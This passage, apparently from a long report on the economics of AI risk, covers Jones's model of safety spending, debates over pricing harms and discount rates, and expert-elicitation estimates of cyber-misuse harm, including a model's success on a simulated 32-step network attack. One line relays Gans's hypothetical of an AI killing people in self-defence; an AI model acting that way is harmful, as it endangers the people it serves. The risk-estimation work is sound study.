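Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones set δ at 1 per cent, φ and ξ at one half, and T at ten years, and gave no weight to future generations. At the best s, another dollar spent on safety saves lives worth a dollar of consumption. This s came to 15.8 per cent of GDP, which would cut the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

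| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 per cent | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5 |

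Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was small and hard to reduce. He concluded that spending at least 1 per cent is usually justified. Gilson (2026), in a summary for Stanford's business school, puts that minimum at more than $310 billion a year. A Goldman Sachs forecast cited in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) put total American investment in AI at 1.8 per cent of GDP in 2026.

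However, the model's shares look too high for its own assumptions. If removing a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 a person, halving that risk is worth $50,000. Over ten years that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP. This is the most anyone should pay, even for a programme certain to halve the risk, and the 15.8 per cent is well above it.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption lost to it. Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the best share at a 1 per cent risk falls to zero. The 15.8 per cent share then corresponds to a 10 per cent risk, and the 8.3 per cent share to a 5 per cent risk.

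That weakens the claim that even a 1 per cent risk justifies enormous spending, but it doesn't refute the case for spending more. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Counting one future generation would bring the best share to spend at a 1 per cent risk back to about 5 per cent. The first few billion dollars of research might also reduce the risk much faster than the model assumes.

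The price of a life is also hard to apply to a risk as large as Jones's 1 per cent, which is some 300 times the average American worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at work (about 1 in 30,000). Few households could pay $100,000 a head to avoid such a risk, and many people would not accept it for any sum, so the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept becomes enormous.

### How other economists replied

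In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised the paper's boldness but doubted its comparison with Covid-19. He pointed out that the pandemic killed identifiable people and that the cost of fighting it was clear, while the odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown. He also asked whether human extinction is the same loss as the deaths of all individuals added together. Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast it develops, so they would delay its benefits as well as cost money.

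Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, questioned valuing a life at $10 million. According to Gans in *i think we will be ok*, she inferred from spending on asteroid protection that society values a life at closer to $750,000. At that value, the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero at a 1 per cent risk, even without the correction for units. But asteroid budgets reflect what politicians chose to fund, and politicians may have neglected the problem. Gans disputed the probability of catastrophe. He argued that people won't threaten an AI they find economically valuable, so it would have no need to kill them in self-defence. That argument addresses only one way a catastrophe could happen.

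Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, came closer to Jones's side. In September, he argued in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026) that Americans should be more willing to lose their bet on AI. He wrote that the trillions of dollars invested are small beside possible gains and losses in the quadrillions. He added that how to share the gains is an ethical question, on which economists have no special authority.

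In *One Quadrillion Dollars* (2026), Wolfers and the journalist Stacey Vanek Smith valued a permanent 50 per cent rise in American productivity at about $300 trillion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the gain would justify a risk of almost 9 per cent that everyone dies. Hardly anyone would accept that risk, which is a good reason not to assess it using a value of life derived from warehouse wages.

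The Clark Center Forum at the University of Chicago, which polls prominent economists from many universities, asked its American panel in *Regulating AI* whether deploying AI is a better way to assess its harms than slowing it down. Eight agreed, 11 disagreed and 17 were uncertain. When it asked its European panel whether slowing down would be the better way, 10 agreed, 11 disagreed and 18 were uncertain. One of the 10, Silvana Tenreyro, cited Jones's work on existential risk. Several of the doubters objected to the remedy rather than to the size of the harm, saying that no country could slow AI alone.

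The center's 2026 poll of finance experts covered a different danger, whether too much money depends on AI. Steve Kaplan, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, thought the amount of money depending on AI probably put the economy at risk, but that the expected benefits justified the risk. None of these polls covered the value of avoiding extinction, so they neither support nor contradict Jones's figure.

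### Should everything be in money?

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued in *Priceless* (2004) that pricing life, health and nature makes moral questions look technical. One of their concerns was who bears the harm. Suppose a voice-cloning tool is worth $1 to each of 100 million users, while criminals use it to steal $100,000 from each of 200 people. Someone who sees only the net benefit of $80 million cannot tell that 200 people lost their savings.

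A total also lets a large enough benefit outweigh a violation of rights, such as a bank's refusal to lend to members of an ethnic minority.

Defenders of pricing reply that refusing to name a price doesn't avoid the trade-off. A government that rejects a $50 million safeguard expected to save ten lives has implicitly valued each life at less than $5 million. Defenders also warn that officials will treat anything without a price as worthless.

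In January 2026, the EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone, while still pricing the costs to industry. Readers of its analyses can no longer tell how much weight the agency gives to such a death.

Defenders of pricing predicted this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. An administration that already wanted looser rules may have dropped the prices for that reason, so the missing prices may not have caused the looser rules. The case does show that leaving out a price doesn't by itself give rights or fairness the extra weight that critics of pricing would hope for.

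### Keeping several units

An account can instead list each harm in its own units, with a money figure only where the evidence supports one. A rough version for the United States in 2025, using Muller's pollution estimates, the FBI's fraud complaints and the survey by Perlis and colleagues, might look like this:

| Harm | In its own units | In money | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre pollution due to AI | About 70 early deaths and 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide | $3.7 billion | People downwind, and the whole world |
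| AI-related fraud | 22,364 complaints | $0.9 billion in reported losses | Victims |
| Depression linked to daily AI use | Anywhere from fewer cases to 1.4 million more | Not included | Mostly users |
| Weaker skills | No national measurement | None | Users and people who rely on them |
| Discriminatory refusals of loans or jobs | Number unknown | Deliberately unpriced | Applicants |
| Weaker elections and shared knowledge | No agreed measure | None | Everyone |

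The money column adds up to $4.6 billion. Including $140 billion for depression would make the total about thirty times larger on the basis of a correlation, while omitting the row from the table would treat the harm as zero. The table shows that the most uncertain harm could also be the largest.

Busy readers of such a table may look only at the monetary figures, and a developer could choose units that make a harm look tiny, such as deaths per billion queries. The table also doesn't show how many wrongful refusals matter as much as one death. Whoever makes the decision has to judge that, and can at least do it openly.

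A harm without a price can still inform a decision. Suppose a safeguard that protects users' skills would cost $20 million a year for a chatbot with 200 million users. We can decide whether the safeguard is worthwhile by judging whether protecting those skills is worth more than ten cents a year per user, without estimating their full value.

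## Discounting harms that come later

A safeguard costs money now, but some of the harm it prevents may not appear for decades. An analyst therefore discounts a harm that comes t years from now:

Present value = future harm ÷ (1 + r)^t

Analysts remove inflation first, so the discount rate, r, is not an allowance for rising prices.

Suppose children who use a chatbot today grow up with weaker skills, and this costs $1 billion 30 years from now. The present value of that damage is $742 million at a discount rate of 1 per cent, $552 million at 2 per cent, $412 million at 3 per cent and $131 million at 7 per cent. A $300 million safeguard that would prevent all of it is worth its cost at 3 per cent but not at 7 per cent.

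The rate matters much less over short periods. The same damage in five years would be worth $863 million at 3 per cent and $713 million at 7 per cent. For fraud and other quick harms, uncertainty about the size of the damage is a far bigger problem than uncertainty about the right rate.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for the rate goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928:

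r = d + e × g

The first term, d, is impatience, or how much less a society cares about wellbeing next year than wellbeing now. The term g is growth in consumption per head, and e measures how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and e is 1.5. People will be 2 per cent richer next year, so an extra dollar will add about 3 per cent less to their wellbeing than it would today. If d is 1 per cent, society values that dollar another 1 per cent less because it comes later. Losing a dollar today is then about as bad as losing $1.04 next year, so r is 4 per cent.

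More formally, an extra dollar is worth c^(−e) to someone who consumes c. If consumption grows at rate g, the exact rule is 1 + r = (1 + d) × (1 + g)^e. The formula above closely approximates this rule when the rates are small.

The term e plays the same role as η in the income weights, which count a poor person's dollar for more than a rich person's. When e is 1.5, a dollar to someone twice as rich counts for about 35 cents. An analyst who cares a lot about inequality should therefore give future losses less weight if future people will be richer, and more weight if they will be poorer. If consumption shrinks by 1 per cent a year, r is minus 0.5 per cent, and the $1 billion of damage in 30 years counts as about $1.16 billion today.

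### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers was about climate change. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern put the damage from one more ton of carbon at $311, while the American economist William Nordhaus put it at $20. (A ton of carbon makes almost 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so these come to about $85 and $5 per ton of carbon dioxide.) Stern expected faster warming, more damage from extreme weather and less scope for people to adapt. But Parry and colleagues report that Nordhaus attributed most of the gap to the discount rate. Stern used about 1 per cent, while most earlier studies had used 3 to 5 per cent.

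Much of the damage from warming comes a century or more after the emissions, so the discount rate matters a great deal. Damage of $1 billion in 100 years is worth $370 million today at 1 per cent, but $20 million at 4 per cent. Nordhaus expected the problem to grow. His carbon price rose to $84 a ton by 2050 and $270 by 2100, so he favoured modest cuts in emissions at first and deeper ones later.

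Stern set d close to zero on ethical grounds, because he thought a person's suffering matters just as much if they are born later. Ramsey had earlier called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Market interest rates show how people trade their own present against their own future, but people who are not yet born cannot lend, borrow or vote.

The discount rate can be above zero even when d is zero. If e is 1.5 and growth is 2 per cent, the rate is still 3 per cent, because future people will be richer. Stern's rate was low partly because he also set e at 1.

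Nordhaus argued that spending to prevent future harm should be compared with investing the same money. If businesses earn 7 per cent on their investments, $131 million invested now becomes $1 billion in 30 years. Spending $300 million today to prevent $1 billion of damage in 30 years then leaves the victims worse off than investing the $300 million and giving them the proceeds. He also argued that very low discount rates lead to absurd conclusions. He calculated that, under Stern's method, people today should give up more than half a year's world consumption to prevent a permanent 0.1 per cent loss of consumption starting in 2200.

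The investment argument is sound if somebody sets up the fund and pays the victims, but usually nobody does. A company that saves $300 million by leaving out a safeguard pays the money to shareholders or spends it on the next model, and the children with weaker skills get nothing. A market rate still helps in comparing two ways of benefiting the same people, such as a safeguard and a school programme, but it is a poor measure of how much an uncompensated loss matters.

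### Why an uncertain rate should fall over time

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in 1998 that economists do not need to agree on one discount rate to draw a conclusion about the distant future. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, his method is to average the present values calculated at each rate instead of averaging the rates.

| When $1 billion of damage occurs | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
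|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | $990 million | $935 million | $962 million | 3.9% |
| In 30 years | $742 million | $131 million | $437 million | 2.8% |
| In 100 years | $370 million | $1 million | $185 million | 1.7% |

At 7 per cent, damage a century away has almost no present value, so nearly all of the average comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 per cent. The further away the damage is, the closer the single rate that gives the same average gets to the lowest rate that might be right.

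The French economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the same method seems to give the opposite answer when an analyst calculates future values instead of present ones. A dollar invested for 100 years becomes $2.70 at 1 per cent and $868 at 7 per cent, so the high rate dominates the average. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by allowing for a dollar mattering less when everybody is richer. Both calculations then give a rate that falls over time.

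The argument also holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If growth is high in some years and low in others, the differences mostly cancel out over a century. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, tested this with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs were too small and too brief to lower the discount rate much. It fell substantially only when they allowed for the chance that growth settles at a different rate for a very long time, a change that AI could cause.

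### What governments use

Britain and the United States have recently moved in opposite directions.

| Guidance | Main rate | $1 billion of damage in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Britain until 2026 | 3.5% | $356 million |
| Britain's new rate | 3% | $412 million |
| US regulations, 2023 guidance, now withdrawn | 2% | $552 million |
| US regulations, 2003 guidance, now back in force | 3% and 7% | $412 million and $131 million |

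Of the two American rates from 2003, the 3 per cent approximates what savers earned on government debt, and the 7 per cent approximates what businesses earned on their investments before tax. The Biden administration replaced them in November 2023 with a rate of 2 per cent that fell gradually for effects after 2079. Because regulations can still displace private investment, the new guidance accounted for that separately with a "shadow price of capital". According to *Circular A-4* (2025), any cost that displaces investment is scaled up and then discounted at the same rate as everything else.

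*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024, and that the White House budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. That April the budget director also withdrew the matching guidance for federal spending programmes and restored the 1992 version, which has a standard rate of 7 per cent (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The EPA then removed a link to the 2 per cent guidance from COBRA, its tool for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

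Britain built its rate from the Ramsey rule. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) breaks the old 3.5 per cent rate into 0.5 per cent for impatience, 2 per cent for growth with e at 1, and 1 per cent for "catastrophic risk". Freeman and Groom, who reviewed the rate for the Treasury, thought the growth figure was out of date and e was too low. They recommended growth of 1.5 per cent and an e of 1.25, left impatience alone, and subtracted 0.5 per cent for the danger of rare economic disasters, which gave a rate of 1.875 per cent.

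The reviewers treated this as a rough guide and compared it with other evidence, including the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which were slightly above 2 per cent. They settled on 2 per cent for risk-free benefits, then added 1 percentage point because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. Parashuraman of Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Treasury would adopt the resulting 3 per cent rate. The Treasury accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026).

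Britain's earlier guidance also partly adopted Stern's view. For effects more than 50 years away, officials had to repeat the calculation without impatience. Damage of $1 billion in 100 years came to about $51 million by the standard method and $77 million without impatience, so impatience alone accounted for about $26 million of the reduction. Freeman and Groom recommended dropping this test. They preferred a single set of rates, with undiscounted costs and benefits listed by year so that ministers could discuss fairness separately.

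Experts disagree less than these official rates suggest. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues, including Freeman and Groom, surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The median long-term rate they recommended was 2 per cent. More than three-quarters found that rate acceptable, and over 90 per cent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. Very few would have chosen 7 per cent. The median rate for impatience alone was 0.5 per cent, but the most common answer was zero.

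### What discounting does to the cost of smoking

Tobacco shows that a higher discount rate can make one part of an account smaller and another part larger. Someone who smokes a pack a day for 50 years and loses 6.1 years of life, the average in Gruber and Köszegi's work, loses about three hours per pack. At $250,000 for a healthy year, those hours are worth about $84. But if the smoker loses them 50 years after buying the pack, their present value is $19 at 3 per cent and less than $3 at 7 per cent. Discounting reduces the value of the harm from a teenager's first packs the most, because that harm is furthest away.

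The net cost to other people can instead rise with the discount rate. Suppose a pack adds 50 cents to other people's medical bills after 30 years, and an early death saves them $1 in pensions after 50 years. Without discounting, the pack saves others 50 cents. At 3 per cent, the saving is worth 23 cents and the cost 21 cents, so the pack still saves others 2 cents. At 5 per cent, the saving is worth 9 cents and the cost 12 cents, so the pack costs others 3 cents.

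Manning and colleagues found that smokers imposed a small net cost on others when future costs and savings were discounted at 5 per cent, but produced a net saving without discounting. The finding of a net cost therefore depended partly on the discount rate. An AI account could have the same problem if it counted early savings, such as lower wage bills, against later costs, such as retraining people who never learned a skill. A high discount rate would then favour the product.

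### If AI speeds up growth

All these official rates rest on the assumption that growth will continue at roughly its past pace. Many of the people Freeman and Groom surveyed expected British growth to fall from 1.5 to 1 per cent a year over the next century. In some forecasts about AI, growth instead rises to 10 per cent a year or more once machines can do most work.

If d is 1 per cent and e is 1.5, growth of 2 per cent gives a discount rate of 4 per cent, and $1 billion of damage in 30 years has a present value of $308 million. Growth of 10 per cent gives a rate of 16 per cent and a present value of about $12 million. On that reasoning, the faster AI makes the world richer, the less its delayed harms matter, and a developer could justify ignoring almost any harm that takes a generation to appear.

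The arithmetic is right for some losses. After 30 years of 10 per cent growth, people would consume about 17 times as much as they do now. If a fraudster stole $1,000 from one of them, the loss would hurt about as much as losing $14 does today.

Discounting at 16 per cent understates the harm when the damage is not a fixed sum of money. People who are 17 times richer would pay much more to avoid a risk of death, and an hour of their time would be worth more too. If the value of the harm rises in step with income, it grows by 10 per cent a year while being discounted at 16 per cent. The net discount rate is then about 6 per cent, and the present value is $174 million.

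| How the harm's value changes | Present value with 2% growth | Present value with 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same in dollars | $308 million | $12 million |
| It rises half as fast as income | $412 million | $44 million |
| It rises in step with income | $552 million | $174 million |
| It rises one and a half times as fast as income | $742 million | $742 million |
| It stays the same, but the victims' income does not grow | $742 million | $742 million |

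British practice already allows for this when valuing health. The earlier guidance discounted health effects at 1.5 per cent, because an extra year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate rate and instead let the money value of health grow by about 2 per cent a year, which has nearly the same effect. They want better evidence on how fast this value grows. That evidence would matter a great deal for AI, because moving from the second row of the table to the fourth multiplies the answer by 17 when growth is fast.

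The last row covers victims who do not share in the growth, a group that can't be seen in an average. If AI makes shareholders rich while a translator's income stays the same, a dollar will mean as much to her in 30 years as it does now, so only impatience reduces the present value of her future losses. If her income falls, the discount rate for those losses may be negative.

An economist on Nordhaus's side could reply that fast growth also makes compensation cheap. If investments return 16 per cent, $12 million set aside today would grow to $1 billion in 30 years, which could then be paid to the victims. A developer that put the money into a fund for them could fairly use the lower figure, but one that only points out that somebody could do so is in the same position as the company that saved on its safeguard.

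Weitzman's argument is useful here because nobody knows whether growth will be 2 per cent or 10 per cent. Suppose each is equally likely and the harm stays the same in dollars. Averaging the two growth rates gives 6 per cent, which implies a discount rate of 10 per cent and a present value of $57 million. Averaging the two present values instead gives $160 million, nearly three times as much, and almost all of that comes from the 2 per cent case. Compared with certain growth of 2 per cent, an even chance of 10 per cent growth therefore reduces the present value of a delayed harm only by about half, even for the kind of harm that growth shrinks most.

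### What interest rates suggest

Bond markets offer a way to check whether investors expect such growth. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that the prospect of very powerful AI should push up interest rates whether it goes well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. They argued that low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither outcome in the coming decades.

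In June 2026, 30-year British government bonds paid 2.2 per cent above inflation, according to the Bank of England figures that Freeman and Groom cite. With d at 1 per cent and e at 1.5, that return corresponds to growth of 0.8 per cent a year. Investors sure of 10 per cent growth a year, and of their own share in it, would have demanded about 16 per cent above inflation.

However, these yields are weak evidence about smaller probabilities. A bond's price, like Weitzman's present values, reflects an average over possible futures. If investors thought there was a 10 per cent chance of 10 per cent growth and otherwise expected 2 per cent, the 30-year rate would rise only from 4 to about 4.4 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years would add about as much. Changes in pension rules or government borrowing could easily hide a movement of that size.

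In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall after major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either lowered their forecasts of growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Either would be a surprising response to better AI, and with so few releases, other news may have contributed to the fall in yields.

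Yields can also move for reasons unrelated to average growth. A worker who fears that AI will take her job saves more, which pushes rates down even if the economy is about to boom. Caleb Maresca described an opposite effect in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). If people who own more when AI arrives will control more of its labour, everyone wants to hold wealth at that moment and will lend only for a high return. In his model, this competition raises one-year rates from about 3 per cent to between 10 and 16 per cent. A high interest rate caused by competition for wealth would not be a reason to care less about later victims.

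Bond yields today support a discount rate near 2 per cent, not 16, for harms that carry no special risk. Freeman and Groom recommend reviewing Britain's rate early if growth forecasts change substantially or if bond yields move far from that rate. A sustained rise in long-term yields would also be a reason to redo the accounts of AI, if yields rose because investors had begun to expect faster growth.

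### Extinction and the discount rate

Even someone with no impatience at all has one reason to discount, which is that there may be nobody left to suffer a later harm. If h is the chance of extinction each year, the rule becomes:

r = d + h + e × g

Stern set d at 0.1 per cent a year, solely to account for the possibility of human extinction. That rate implies a chance of nearly 10 per cent that humanity dies out within a century. If AI raised the risk to 1 per cent a year, the chance of extinction within 30 years would be about 26 per cent. With the other terms as before, the discount rate would be 5 per cent instead of 4, and $1 billion of damage 30 years from now would be valued at $231 million today instead of $308 million.

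If used carelessly, the formula favors reckless developers, because more dangerous models raise h and so make their own delayed harms look smaller. The analyst therefore has to count the extinction risk that a release adds as a separate harm before using h to discount any others.

A small h also has a large effect on how much the distant future counts. Suppose that every year of human existence is equally valuable, however rich people are, and that d is zero. The future is then worth about 1,000 times a single year if the yearly extinction risk is 0.1 per cent, but only about 500 times if the risk is 0.2 per cent. A policy that permanently halved the risk would therefore double the value of everything that comes after. But raising d to 1 per cent cuts the 1,000 to about 90, so the case for such a policy depends heavily on d, which most ethicists and many economists think should be zero.

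Disasters that people survive lower the discount rate, because they leave people poorer and so make a dollar saved for that time worth more. Freeman and Groom therefore subtract 0.5 per cent for rare disasters. They found that the old 1 per cent for catastrophic risk had mixed extinction with individual deaths and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unknown proportions. Read as extinction alone, it would imply a 63 per cent chance of extinction within a century. They kept the 1 per cent, but as an allowance for the ordinary risk that a project brings most of its benefits in good times.

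They also proposed a lower rate of 1.5 per cent for projects that do most good in a crisis, such as preparing for pandemics. A safeguard that kept hospitals running when a widely used AI system failed could arguably qualify. Preventing $1 billion of damage in 30 years would then be worth $640 million today instead of $412 million. Officials would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower rate. Most safeguards would not qualify, because they prevent harms such as fraud and poor advice, which also do damage in good years.

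### Objections to the Ramsey framework

Some critics think economists should not use this framework for AI at all. In *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that favours light regulation, attacks Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model of AI regulation for relying on the framework. CEI considers it scientifically shaky and fears that AI economics, like climate economics before it, will become a way to advance a political agenda.

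The suspicion has some basis, since d and e are partly moral judgments, and a formula can make them look like measurements. Stern and Nordhaus used the same equation and reached very different prices. But the framework does not consistently favour regulation. With 10 per cent growth, it gives delayed harms almost no weight, which would suit a developer. Rejecting the framework does not remove the moral judgment either. Using the market rate leaves out the preferences of people not yet born, and using no rate treats a loss to people 17 times richer as equal to a loss today.

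A more serious objection is that the Ramsey rule describes a single typical person whose consumption grows smoothly. Suppose AI doubles the income of four-fifths of the population and cuts the income of the other fifth by 90 per cent. Average income rises by 62 per cent, and applying the rule to that average treats everyone in the future as richer. But if e is 1.5 for each person, total wellbeing falls by as much as if everyone had lost 30 per cent of their income.

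The rule also assumes that the decision being assessed won't affect growth. This works for a decision too small to change the path of the economy, such as whether to add a safeguard to one chatbot. But if a decision could raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent, the discount rate differs between the two possible futures, and neither rate is right for comparing them. For "transformational" projects, which may change the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the standard rates with an explicit welfare analysis, which estimates how well off people would be with and without the project.

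For most releases, that would take far more work than the decision justifies. Freeman and Groom advise against testing several discount rates, and a fixed rate stops developers from picking the one that makes their product look best. But fixing the rate at 3 per cent also fixes a forecast of growth, which is one of the main things in dispute. A developer could instead fix d and e in advance, publish the undiscounted harm for each year and each group of victims, and give the total under both slow and fast growth.

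## Estimating harm before release

An analyst can discount a future harm only after somebody has estimated it, and before a model is used there are no victims to count. Researchers have begun to estimate, in dollars, the harm a release could do through deliberate misuse such as cybercrime, but they have barely started on slow harms such as the gradual loss of people's skills.

### Attempts, success and damage

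Estimates of misuse usually combine three numbers:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals send 1,000 fake invoices a year to the businesses in a city, the businesses pay 2 per cent of them, and each payment is $5,000. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. A new model then helps the criminals send 1,500 invoices a year and makes them convincing enough that the businesses pay 3 per cent. The expected harm rises by $125,000, to $225,000. Either change alone would have added $50,000, but together they add more than $100,000 because the extra invoices are also more convincing.

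Many crimes take several steps, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of four steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, about 6 per cent of attempts succeed. A model that makes one step certain doubles that to about 12 per cent, but cannot raise it further without also helping with at least one of the other steps.

### From test scores to dollars

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to estimate these numbers for a model that is not yet in use. Researchers choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method, and use past cases to estimate the harm each would cause without AI. They then ask experts to estimate how many attackers there would be, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do if a model could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Repeating the question for about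 five levels of difficulty gives a curve that links test scores to harm. The developer of a new model can then run the test and read the estimated harm off the curve.

The experts give a range for each number, first alone and then again after discussing their answers. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible results.

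In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm from seven of them. The work is slow. Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and a single scenario required up to 50 estimates from each. For the other scenarios, they had an AI model answer as five different experts.

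On the scenario both groups estimated, the AI's answers about chances of success were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its answers about quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimate of the added harm was sometimes more than ten times the AI's. The humans were not always careful, and one gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for those without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

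Relying on expert judgment has a respectable precedent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. But nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable records for AI.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, doubts that breaking the problem into steps helps at all, and would instead ask experts directly how much harm to expect. Experts who judge the total can allow for routes to harm that a list of steps leaves out. But breaking the estimate into steps lets two experts who disagree tenfold about the total find out which number they disagree about.

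### Pricing one model's cyber misuse

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare ways of releasing one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. In a test, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model released before April 2026 had completed the attack.

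They started from the estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divided it among ten types of attack. In one type, low-skilled criminals make 80 million attempts a year to take over people's accounts, 10 per cent succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. With the model available to anyone, there are 16 million more attempts, 12 per cent of which succeed, adding $19.2 billion. The table groups the ten types by attacker.

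| Attackers | Harm without the model ($ billion a year) | Added harm if the model is public ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled criminals making many attempts | 120 | 26.4 |
| Organised fraudsters and extortionists, mostly attacking smaller targets | 140 | 23.3 |
| Skilled groups attacking large companies | 150 | 18.0 |
| Elite groups attacking well-defended targets | 60 | 0.2 |
| Attackers with the resources of a state | 30 | 0.01 |
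| Total | 500 | 67.9 |

They then multiplied the added harm by a factor for each release condition, with a public service set at 1.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 135.8 |
| Public service | 1 | 67.9 |
| Public service with strong safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, rising to 0.09 for states | 0.32 |
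| Internal use | About 0 | Less than 0.01 |

Downloadable weights get the highest multiplier because users can copy them and remove the safeguards. Vetting keeps out most petty criminals but few states, because states can set up convincing front companies.

Anterola and colleagues compared the results with $1 billion, a figure from Californian and New York law. This is about 1.5 per cent of $67.9 billion, so to stay below it, a developer would have to cut criminals' exposure to the model to about that share of what it would be with a public service. In their table, safety filters alone leave exposure far above that level, while vetting brings it well below.

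### How far to trust the $67.9 billion

The authors chose nearly all the inputs themselves. They call the numbers illustrative and say that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent checks. They picked the number of attempts, success rates and damages for the ten types of attack so that the harm would total $500 billion. These choices are rough. For the most serious types, they imply about seven attacks a year that each do $3 billion or more of damage, including at least one that does $10 billion. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, and attacks that large have not happened every year since.

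The test result also matters less than it seems. If the model had failed all ten attempts, the added harm would still be $49.9 billion, because the test affects only the estimate for skilled groups attacking large companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, would add $55.9 billion. If a model as capable as GPT-5.5 were already public, releasing Mythos Preview would add only $12 billion more.

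Other choices could move the total a long way in either direction:

- The calculation counts only extra attempts. If the criminals already at work also succeeded as often as the newcomers in the first three groups, the added harm would be about $164 billion.
- It assumes that AI does nothing for defenders. If AI stopped all the added harm from the first two groups, $18.25 billion would remain.
- The 60 per cent success rate against large companies comes from the simulated network. A separate calculation, using chances for each step that the authors took from Murray and colleagues, gives 8.4 per cent, which would cut that group's added harm from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.
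- Lukosiute and colleagues thought the true cost of cybercrime could be as low as $100 billion. Every figure would then be a fifth as large.

The authors conclude that the added harm from a public service exceeds $1 billion anywhere in the range for the cost of cybercrime. This holds when only that cost changes, but combining the last three points lowers the total to about $0.55 billion. Although unlikely, this combination shows that the conclusion is less secure than testing one assumption at a time suggests.

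The result for vetted customers is less certain. It depends on multipliers that nobody has measured, and it would exceed $1 billion if they were a little over three times too low. To measure them, auditors would need to find out how often criminals pass identity checks, how often users bypass the filters, and how well the company protects the model from theft.

The comparison with the law is also imperfect, as the authors acknowledge. The law's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Two of the ten types of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average, and the authors estimate that public access would add one successful attack of those two types about every 380 years. The $67.9 billion estimate is therefore either 68 times the threshold or almost irrelevant to it, depending on whether small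 losses are added together. A social-cost account should add them together, because a thousand people who lose $10,000 each lose as much in total as one company that loses $10 million.

### Why biology has no number

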